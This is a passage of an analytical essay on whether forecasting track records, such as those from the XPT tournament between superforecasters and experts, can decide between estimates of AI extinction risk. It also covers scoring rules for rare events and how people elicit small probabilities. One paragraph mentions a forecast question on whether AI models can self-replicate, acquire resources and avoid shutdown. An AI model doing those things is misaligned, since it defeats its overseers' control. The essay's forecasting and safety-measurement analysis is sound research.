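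Holden Karnofsky takes a more favorable view of such numbers in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and wanted to answer the objection that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. He asked Arb Research to score predictions, most of them for 30 or more years ahead, from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

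| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

The shares leave out ambiguous predictions. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly predicted that cars would hover a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke and hardly at all by Heinlein, and concluded that reasonably thoughtful people can say something useful about the distant future.

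That seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks the distant future is completely unpredictable. But the scoring has serious weaknesses, some of which Karnofsky acknowledges. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in an average. The scorers also judged difficulty in hindsight. Asimov and Clarke did better on the "difficult" predictions than on the full set, which suggests that the ratings don't measure difficulty very well. Karnofsky argues that past futurists could make interesting predictions with a decent chance of being right, even if they were overconfident. That is little reassurance about a catastrophe forecast, because the forecast is itself a probability, which overconfidence would distort.

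The blogger Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He scored people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found accuracy rates of 7% for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Several others made predictions too vague to score. Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and learned from earlier mistakes. He had picked these more accurate predictors from memory because he already thought they had done well, and he admits that this may have biased the comparison.

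Kurzweil's scores vary widely depending on the judge. Admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia, but Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7%. In a separate project, volunteers assessed predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. According to Karnofsky, they found about as many true as false among the predictions for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 24% of those for 2019 as true or weakly true and 67% as false or weakly false. This is a rare comparison of one person's forecasts at 10 and 20 years, and accuracy fell by about half. But Kurzweil may have made bolder predictions for the later date, and if so, the longer horizon doesn't explain the whole decline.

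Past predictions about AI itself are even harder to turn into a record. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including the expectations of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Five predictions chosen for their fame can't show how accurate AI predictions usually are. In an earlier paper, Armstrong and Sotala sorted AI predictions into types, including conditional ones such as the claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can score that claim until such an AI exists. Erik's 2.5% and Dina's 10% chances of catastrophe are also conditional on very capable AI, so nobody can score them yet either.

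## A tournament that asked the same people short-range and century-long questions

Tetlock and colleagues couldn't show whether the individual forecasters who did best at five years also did best at 25. Nobody can make that comparison for AI catastrophe by 2100, because no long-range outcomes exist yet. But researchers can check whether people who do well on short-range questions agree about the long-range danger. In the XPT, the same people answered both kinds of question, and some of the short-range questions have since resolved.

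### Who took part and what they did

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. A post that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers must be swapped, because the same post lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

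The institute looked for experts at organizations working on existential risk, in university departments and research labs, and through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. The experts' forecasts therefore shouldn't be read as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

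According to Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and could revise their answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organizers said that the team had spent about six months writing definitions. AI extinction, for example, meant that AI had wiped out humanity or left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

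Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-range stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT paid participants for accuracy where outcomes would be known soon enough. For forecasts about years after 2030, it rewarded them for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

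The organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce agreed estimates, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. But four months of discussion hardly moved either side, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

### How far apart the groups were

| Median forecast of AI extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
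|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' forecast divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. (The medians for extinction from any cause, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, are easy to mistake for forecasts about AI.) Estimates also varied enormously within each group. Even excluding any answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for AI was about 100 billion times the lowest.

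After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

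Disagreement about whether AGI would come by 2070 therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap came from disagreement about what would happen afterwards. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. But if it is about right, persuading the superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070 would have raised their estimate to 1%, half the 2% that the experts gave without that assumption.

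### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Clancy counts 59 questions, probably because the larger figure counts the same question once for each date. Some of the 38 may also be the same question asked about different dates, in which case they contain less information than 38 independent results would.

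Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to four outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
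| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are read as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated forecaster's should average about 50%. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the AI experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so each group's four errors may reflect a single mistake. The AI experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters, but this evidence suggests that neither group understood how fast AI was improving.

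Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The overall tie doesn't mean that superforecasters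 and AI experts were equally accurate on AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to beat roughly 84% of individuals if their scores follow a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and no evidence that it beat the trend method.

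Short-range accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a forecast of extinction. The no-change method outscored the individual superforecasters and experts on short-range questions, yet it always puts the chance of human extinction at 0%. That isn't a credible estimate of the danger, because the method doesn't account for anything that could make the future different.

### Accuracy and estimates of the risk by 2100

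The institute then compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their long-range forecasts. It measured accuracy in standard deviations, meaning how far someone was above or below the typical participant, relative to the usual spread. The correlation between accuracy and estimates of a risk would be positive, up to a maximum of 1, if more accurate people consistently gave higher estimates, and negative if they gave lower ones.

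For AI and the other long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and took the median risk estimate in each. It estimated the uncertainty of each median with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the group's members and recalculates the median. From both comparisons, it concluded that short-range accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-range estimates deserve more trust.

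This tournament is the most direct evidence available on how much a short-range record can help in choosing between long-range forecasts of AI catastrophe. It especially undercuts the argument that the superforecasters' lower estimate deserves more trust because they have the best records. On the questions that both superforecasters and experts answered, these superforecasters did no better than the experts. The experts' record gives little reason to prefer their estimate either, since they did better on a few AI questions but worse on climate.

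### How a real relationship could stay hidden

If all 169 participants entered the calculation and the true correlation were zero, about 95% of such studies would find a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15. A result near zero therefore makes a strong relationship between measured accuracy and estimated risk unlikely. A weaker one could easily have gone unnoticed, because a score on 38 questions measures both skill and luck. If the risk estimates themselves contain no random error, then

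observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. Suppose only a quarter comes from skill. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero with this many people. The one-quarter is only an illustration, but with so few questions, several of them closely related, luck must have mattered a lot.

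The risk estimates contain random error too. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events. XPT participants had thought about the subject for months and were probably much less sensitive to wording. But if wording had any influence on their answers, it would have pushed the correlation further towards zero.

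Another limitation is that participants didn't differ much in skill. The institute had selected the superforecasters for accuracy and the experts for knowledge, and both groups did far better than its sample of the educated public. That sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. A relationship that is obvious across the whole population can be hard to see among people who are all fairly good forecasters.

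Adding the public to the comparison wouldn't obviously favor either side. The public's median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts. This figure is weak evidence because the public's answers change easily with the wording, but it does count against the idea that better forecasters are always less worried about AI.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. One forecaster, Farah, might expect all technologies to advance quickly, while another, Georg, expects them to advance slowly. If she beats him on AI benchmarks but loses by the same margin on the price of hydrogen, their overall scores are equal. If people like Farah also tend to give higher estimates of AI risk, those estimates would correlate with accuracy on AI questions but not with overall accuracy.

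Scoring only the AI questions would avoid this problem but leave even fewer results, all influenced by the same burst of progress. A correlation found this way would also be hard to interpret, because people who were right about the pace of progress could still be wrong about the danger.

### Accurate forecasters can disagree without accuracy being irrelevant

The XPT found that accurate forecasters disagree about the risk. This is much weaker than the claim that accuracy has nothing to do with judging the risk, though some people take it to mean the same thing. Suppose the best possible estimate, given everything known today, is 2%, and six people forecast as follows.

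| | Their estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate forecasters | 1%, 2% and 4% | 2% |
| Three inaccurate forecasters | 0.1%, 2% and 40% | 2% |

Both groups have the same median, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the estimates is exactly zero. But the accurate forecasters are never wrong by more than a factor of two, while two of the inaccurate ones are wrong by a factor of 20. The correlation can't show this difference because it only measures whether more accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates, not whether their estimates are closer to a value in the middle.

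A better test of this possibility would be to check whether accurate forecasters' estimates lie closer together than everyone else's. The institute's comparison by quartile doesn't show this, because a median and its margin of error are little guide to how widely individual estimates vary. Accurate forecasters could agree more and still share the same mistake. But if they disagree as much as everyone else, a good record doesn't help us choose among their estimates.

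Even a strong correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range estimates would not have shown who is right about 2100. If the most accurate quarter of participants had given much lower estimates than the others, a reader would still have needed the transfer claim, that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions, to prefer those estimates. In the XPT, even someone who fully accepts that claim has to choose between 0.38% and 3% on other grounds, because it supports neither.

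### Why worried and unworried people can earn the same scores

Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. Two people who give the same forecasts for 2024 will get the same scores, however much they disagree about 2100. This may explain some of the missing correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts.

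Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the results are less likely to embarrass them. Their findings fit this explanation, but also a more charitable one. Someone who thinks that only AI far beyond today's systems could kill everyone has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. Under either explanation, short-range results would do little to show which camp is right.

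A later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked for short-range questions whose answers would narrow disagreement about long-range AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the skeptical group at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and each group said how the answers to various questions about the years up to 2030 would change its view. On average, the best of these questions could be expected to narrow the roughly 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

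One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics said that a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they saw only about a 1% chance of a yes, so the increase they could expect was 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009 percentage points. The average can therefore be small even if the skeptics would change their minds a lot after an event they consider very unlikely.

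The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by then. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. They mostly disagreed about how soon disaster might follow once such AI arrived, and benchmark results from the 2020s can hardly test that.

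### Other forecasters with good records

The forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd also have good records, but they give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster in the XPT. This suggests that good short-range forecasters don't tend towards one view of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of the XPT with other forecasts, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, the Metaculus estimate was 3.99%, compared with 2.13% for the superforecasters.

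These comparisons agree with the XPT's result, since groups with strong records arrive at quite different estimates. But the members of each group don't form their views independently. Many superforecasters, for example, have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. So even if a group's record comes from skill, its view of AI can come from its members influencing one another.

### What the 2030 questions can add

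The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and comparing the new scores with those from 2025 will help show how much the earlier scores depended on luck. If the same people do well again, the scores measure lasting skill, and the near-zero correlation found in 2025 between skill and risk estimates would be much more informative. If the rankings change almost completely, that correlation would mean very little, because the 2025 scores would have been too noisy to reveal a relationship.

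Several questions concern AI's effects on the economy, which the 2025 benchmarks did not test. These include questions about American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the contribution of software and information services to American GDP. Participants also forecast when the first publicly known advanced AI system would appear. Outside AI, they forecast how many international health emergencies would each kill at least 10,000 people by 2030, and both groups expected about two.

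The groups disagree sharply on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, with superforecasters giving it a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be −2.4 and the superforecasters' −4.6. The superforecasters will do better if he doesn't, but only by −0.01 to −0.09. His affirming it would be another serious miss for the superforecasters, but mainly about when AGI arrives. Even assuming AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was only 1%.

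The 2030 extinction forecasts will be almost useless for comparing the groups. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' 0.0001% and the experts' 0.02% will both score almost perfectly. Judging from outcomes whether 0.38% or 3% was the better forecast would take many comparable events.

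## The statistics of scoring forecasts of rare events

Statistical methods can roughly estimate how many comparable events it would take to show whether the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% was the better forecast of AI extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the number is hopelessly large. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at one in a million, and the first has the better record. They say this record wouldn't be evidence for the 1% estimate, because a forecaster can do slightly better on everyday questions while overestimating rare risks ten-thousandfold. They call such overestimation "empirically undetectable". If they are right, no track record could support a very small probability, even if everyone agreed on which past cases resembled an AI catastrophe.

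### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Their argument rests on a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each answer a different long list of yes/no questions, and on both lists the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The experiment assumes, very optimistically, that both forecasters know every true probability. F reports these probabilities exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

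F is the better forecaster by construction. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

To see where these numbers come from, call G's floor ε (here 0.01). F and G differ only on questions whose true probability p is below ε. On such a question, F's expected advantage is

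Log score: p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Brier score: (ε − p)²

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, F's advantage is about ε/4 by log score and ε²/3 by Brier score. Only a share ε of the questions have such low probabilities, so F's average advantages over the whole list are about ε²/4 and ε³/3. With a floor of 1%, these averages are about 0.000025 and 0.0000003.

Chance variation in scores can easily exceed such small differences. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the score on a single question at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only when N is large enough that this standard deviation is smaller than the advantage. Ignoring constants, 1/√N must be about ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score, so N must be about 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively. For a floor of 1%, that is 10⁸ questions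 for the log score and 10¹² for the Brier score.

Including the constants makes the required sample sizes larger still. The variance of the log score on these questions is 0.25, luck affects both forecasters' averages, and a 95% chance of winning requires an advantage of 1.645 standard deviations. F and G would then each need about 2 billion forecasts by log score and 2 trillion by Brier score. These two figures and all later sample sizes are recalculations, not Narayanan and Kapoor's own.

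### The same contest on the same questions

This enormous requirement arises mostly because F and G answer different questions. One of them will get easier questions or luckier outcomes by chance, which makes F's tiny advantage hard to detect. Forecasters usually compete on the same questions, as under Metaculus's Peer score.

If F and G answer the same list, they give identical forecasts whenever the true probability is 1% or more. Their scores on those questions are also identical, whatever happens, so 99% of the questions add no noise to the comparison. By log score, the variance of the difference between them falls to about ε²/4 per question, and the requirement becomes

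N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

That is still a lot of questions, but 99% of them are useless because F and G agree on them. Asking only about events with true probabilities below 1% reduces the number needed by another factor of 100.

| Forecasts needed for F to have a 95% chance of winning | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
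| Different questions, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

The Brier score looked ten thousand times worse than the log score in the original estimate, but it does slightly better when both forecasters answer the same questions. F's advantage in Brier points is very small, but the remaining noise is also very small.

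The figure of 1,100 is approximate. The true probabilities below 1% average 0.5%, so only five or six of those events would happen, and a bell curve describes such small numbers badly. If we count the events directly, F has about a 93% chance of winning after 1,100 questions and needs nearly 1,400 to reach 95%.

The harm from a lower floor is harder to detect. Metaculus accepts no forecast below 0.1%, so every user has the same limit as G, but with a smaller ε. Even if every question were about an event with a true probability below 0.1%, showing that this floor makes forecasts worse would take about 11,000 questions.

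Earthquake researchers already compare forecasts on the same events. They divide a region into small cells, and each model gives the probability of at least one earthquake of a certain size in each cell over, say, five years. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, calculate the difference between two models' scores and put a confidence interval around the average difference. If that difference could be luck, they can say that the data don't yet favor either model.

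Researchers had ranked earthquake models with a score based on betting, but Serafini and colleagues prove that this score generally isn't proper. Even with unlimited data, it can favor a wrong model over the correct one. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule adequately penalizes overestimates of rare risks. This is true of the betting score in some comparisons, but the log and Brier scores can reveal such overestimates given a few thousand suitable questions.

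### The questions that tournaments ask

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasters' actual records is better supported. Even on shared questions, the 110,000 figure is about 64 times the 1,710 resolved questions that Grilo collected from Metaculus in 2023. Many tournaments also deliberately avoid rare events.

The tournaments that identified the first superforecasters had over 400 questions in four years. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organizers wanted questions that were neither hopelessly hard nor so easy that everyone would get them right. They therefore chose events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. F and G would have given the same answers to all of these questions when they opened, so no number of similar questions would have distinguished the two. Some forecasts will have fallen below 1% as a deadline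 approached, but those mostly test whether people notice that time is running out.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way of assessing extreme risks. In reply, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers conceded that they expect the benefits of their methods for selecting and training forecasters to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested whether those methods produce teams that can handle such events. But they added that neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the benefits disappear.

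The same paper shows how rarity affects a forecaster's advantage, using hypothetical numbers roughly based on tournament results. Superforecasters and regular forecasters both raise the alarm before half of the events that happen, but superforecasters also raise it for 16% of the events that don't happen, and regular forecasters for 31%. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, compared with 62% of the regular forecasters'. If only 1% of the events happen, the figures are 3% and 1.6%. The superforecasters' alarms are still almost twice as likely to be correct, but 97% of them are false. The calculation also assumes that superforecasters can tell which rare events will happen as well as they can with ordinary events, which nobody had tested.

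### Separating 0.38% from 3%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A second forecaster who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance would have put the chance of this result at nearly 100%, so the evidence favors the second forecaster by about 20 to 1. If exactly one event had happened, the evidence would instead have favored the first forecaster by about 500 to 1.

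The same method works for the two XPT medians. Imagine a series of independent events, each as likely as AI extinction by 2100, and suppose that either 0.38% or 3% is the right probability for all of them. Each event that doesn't happen shifts the odds slightly towards 0.38%, by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. Each event that does happen shifts them towards 3% by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or 7.9. The average gain in the logarithm of the odds, per event, is

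If 0.38% is right: 0.9962 × ln(1.027) − 0.0038 × ln(7.9) ≈ 0.0187

If 3% is right: 0.03 × ln(7.9) − 0.97 × ln(1.027) ≈ 0.0361

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0. Dividing that by each gain gives about 160 events if the lower figure is right and about 83 if the higher one is. Fewer events are needed in the second case because some will probably happen, and each one that does is strong evidence for 3%.

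These numbers describe the average result, and luck can produce a very different one. Suppose 0.38% is right and 160 events are available.

| Number of events that happen | Chance | Odds in favor of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 71 to 1 |
| One | 33% | 9 to 1 |
| Two or more | 12% | about even, or against it |

With about 350 events, there would be a 95% chance that the evidence would favor the correct figure by at least 20 to 1, whichever of the two is correct.

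A few hundred events is a modest requirement in insurance or medicine, and researchers who study rare outputs of language models can easily exceed it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures the probability that a model responds to a given query with a particular undesired behavior. For many queries, this probability is above zero but below 1%. When millions of people use a model, most of the danger can come from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. The 99th percentile of these probabilities indicates how bad the worst of 100 queries is likely to be, and the 99.99th percentile does the same for 10,000. Researchers can extrapolate from a small sample to a large one, then run the large one to check the forecast.

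Other methods estimate the probability of a single rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much of the probability in a model's internal activity lies in the region that produces the output. It builds on work from 2025 that used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. None of these methods requires good intuitions about tiny probabilities, because researchers can run the model as often as they like.

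Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 will be tested against only one outcome, and no scoring rule can make up for that. With 350 comparable events, either the log score or the Brier score would be adequate. The disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts therefore persists because there are too few comparable events, and a better score wouldn't resolve it. The XPT will add a few results on rare disasters by 2030, including one on whether nuclear weapons cause significant casualties, but these are far fewer than 160 and concern different dangers.

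Someone might try to assemble a few hundred cases from other technologies, such as forecasts of major accidents or of new weapons causing mass death. Apart from the question of whether such cases resemble AI catastrophe at all, their outcomes would have to be independent. If N outcomes have a correlation of r with one another, they contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 350 outcomes are worth about 19. A single war or a general improvement in safety standards could easily produce a correlation of that size.

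### Whether the log score pushes small probabilities up

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the log score encourages forecasters to exaggerate small risks. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. They argue that, under this score, a forecaster who is unsure of the right probability should choose one from the higher end of the plausible range.

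Suppose the true probability is 1%. The table shows how much a forecaster can expect to lose by giving a different answer.

| Answer | Expected loss, log score | Expected loss, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.082 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.00008 |
| 1.9% | 0.003 | 0.00008 |
| 10% | 0.071 | 0.0081 |

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1%. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% are both off by 0.9 percentage points, but the expected log-score penalty is about five times as large for 0.1%, so overestimating is safer than underestimating by the same number of points. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are both off by a factor of ten, and here the penalty is about five times as large for 10%. A forecast would have to be as low as about one in 340,000 to incur the same penalty as 10%. People who disagree about AI catastrophe usually differ by large factors, so the second comparison matters more,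 and it gives them no reason to exaggerate the probability.

The Brier score penalizes an error of a given number of percentage points equally at any probability, so it penalizes underestimates of rare events very little. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of AI extinction were 1%, a person who declared it impossible would have a better expected Brier score than one who said 2.1%. The log score would favor the 2.1% forecast.

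So far we have assumed that the forecaster faces a single true probability. Suppose instead that someone is 90% sure the danger is negligible but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is serious, with a 10% probability of catastrophe if so. The best forecast by log score is the average, 1%, even though this person thinks the risk is most likely close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in a footnote, saying that forecasters have an incentive to report the mean of their range, while the median may be closer to what we normally call a belief.

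The mean can be far above the median. If someone's estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in a million and 10%, the median is about 0.03% and the mean about 0.9%. The Brier score also rewards reporting the mean, so the log score's infinite penalty isn't the reason the higher number is favored. The mean is also the right number to use for most decisions. A person who reports 1% in the earlier example isn't exaggerating, because their own beliefs imply a 1% chance of catastrophe.

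This incentive can't explain the XPT's forecasts for 2100, because under reciprocal scoring no forecaster faced a log penalty if the event happened.

Forecasts of 0% also make the log score hard to use in practice. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used the Brier score to rank forecasters on the site Good Judgment Open because answers of 0% and 100% are fairly common there. The log score would have required replacing those answers with less extreme ones, and no replacement is obviously right. A forecaster who wrongly ruled something out would score −6.9 on that question if 0% were replaced with 0.1%, and −13.8 if it were replaced with one in a million, so the choice could change a forecaster's rank on rare events.

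In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommended the log score for tournaments on existential risk because it distinguishes better between very small probabilities. They also considered punishing underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They rejected the idea because forecasters would no longer have a reason to report what they believe. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, they argued, researchers should explain why smaller risks matter and leave the forecasts alone. This seems right, because a 3% forecast that had been adjusted for the severity of extinction would be useless to anyone trying to work out how likely extinction is, and a policymaker who then made their own adjustment would count the severity twice.

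### Asking people for very small probabilities

All of these calculations assume that a forecaster who says 1% means something different from one who says 0.01%, which is doubtful for most people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%, five times the median forecast of the AI experts in the XPT.

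The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in its survey of the public. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was at first 2%. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in their 2024 interview that the institute then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with their probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

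The two medians for AI differ by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had received new information about AI. The second survey changed both the answer format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. When the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures what they believed, and averaging such answers over more people wouldn't help.

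Superforecasters and AI experts are probably much harder to influence, but at the time of the interview the institute hadn't tried the second format on them. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would change an answer by a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the XPT's two groups.

Karger and colleagues suggested several remedies. One is to break a very unlikely event into steps. A probability of 0.1% is hard to judge directly, but a forecaster may be able to judge three successive steps that each have a 10% chance if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those chances gives 0.1%. Another is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity, such as the number of deaths that forecasters think has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. They also proposed practice in simulated worlds, where people could make forecasts below 1% and find out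 how they had done.

Some forecasting errors are visible before the outcome is known. For example, people sometimes give a war in the next three years a lower probability than a war in just one of those years, which can't be right. Checking for such inconsistencies can expose careless answers, but it can miss a forecaster who overstates every risk tenfold, because those forecasts can still be consistent with each other as long as the probabilities stay low.

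*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's five topics for future research. Karger described one experiment under way in 2024, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. It compares ways of asking about unlikely and moderately likely events. Researchers can ask about events whose frequency they already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, and see which method produces the most accurate answers. With a few hundred participants so far, some methods had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether this would hold up.

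Testing question formats on rare causes of death is a sensible way around the shortage of comparable events, because many such causes have known frequencies. If one format consistently brings people closer to the truth about deaths from lightning and refrigerators, it is reasonable to use it for AI extinction too, and to give less weight to answers from formats that did badly. But this can only correct how people turn a belief into a number. A superforecaster and an AI expert who both know exactly what 0.38% means can still disagree about whether AI is that dangerous.

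## Tests that do not wait for the outcome

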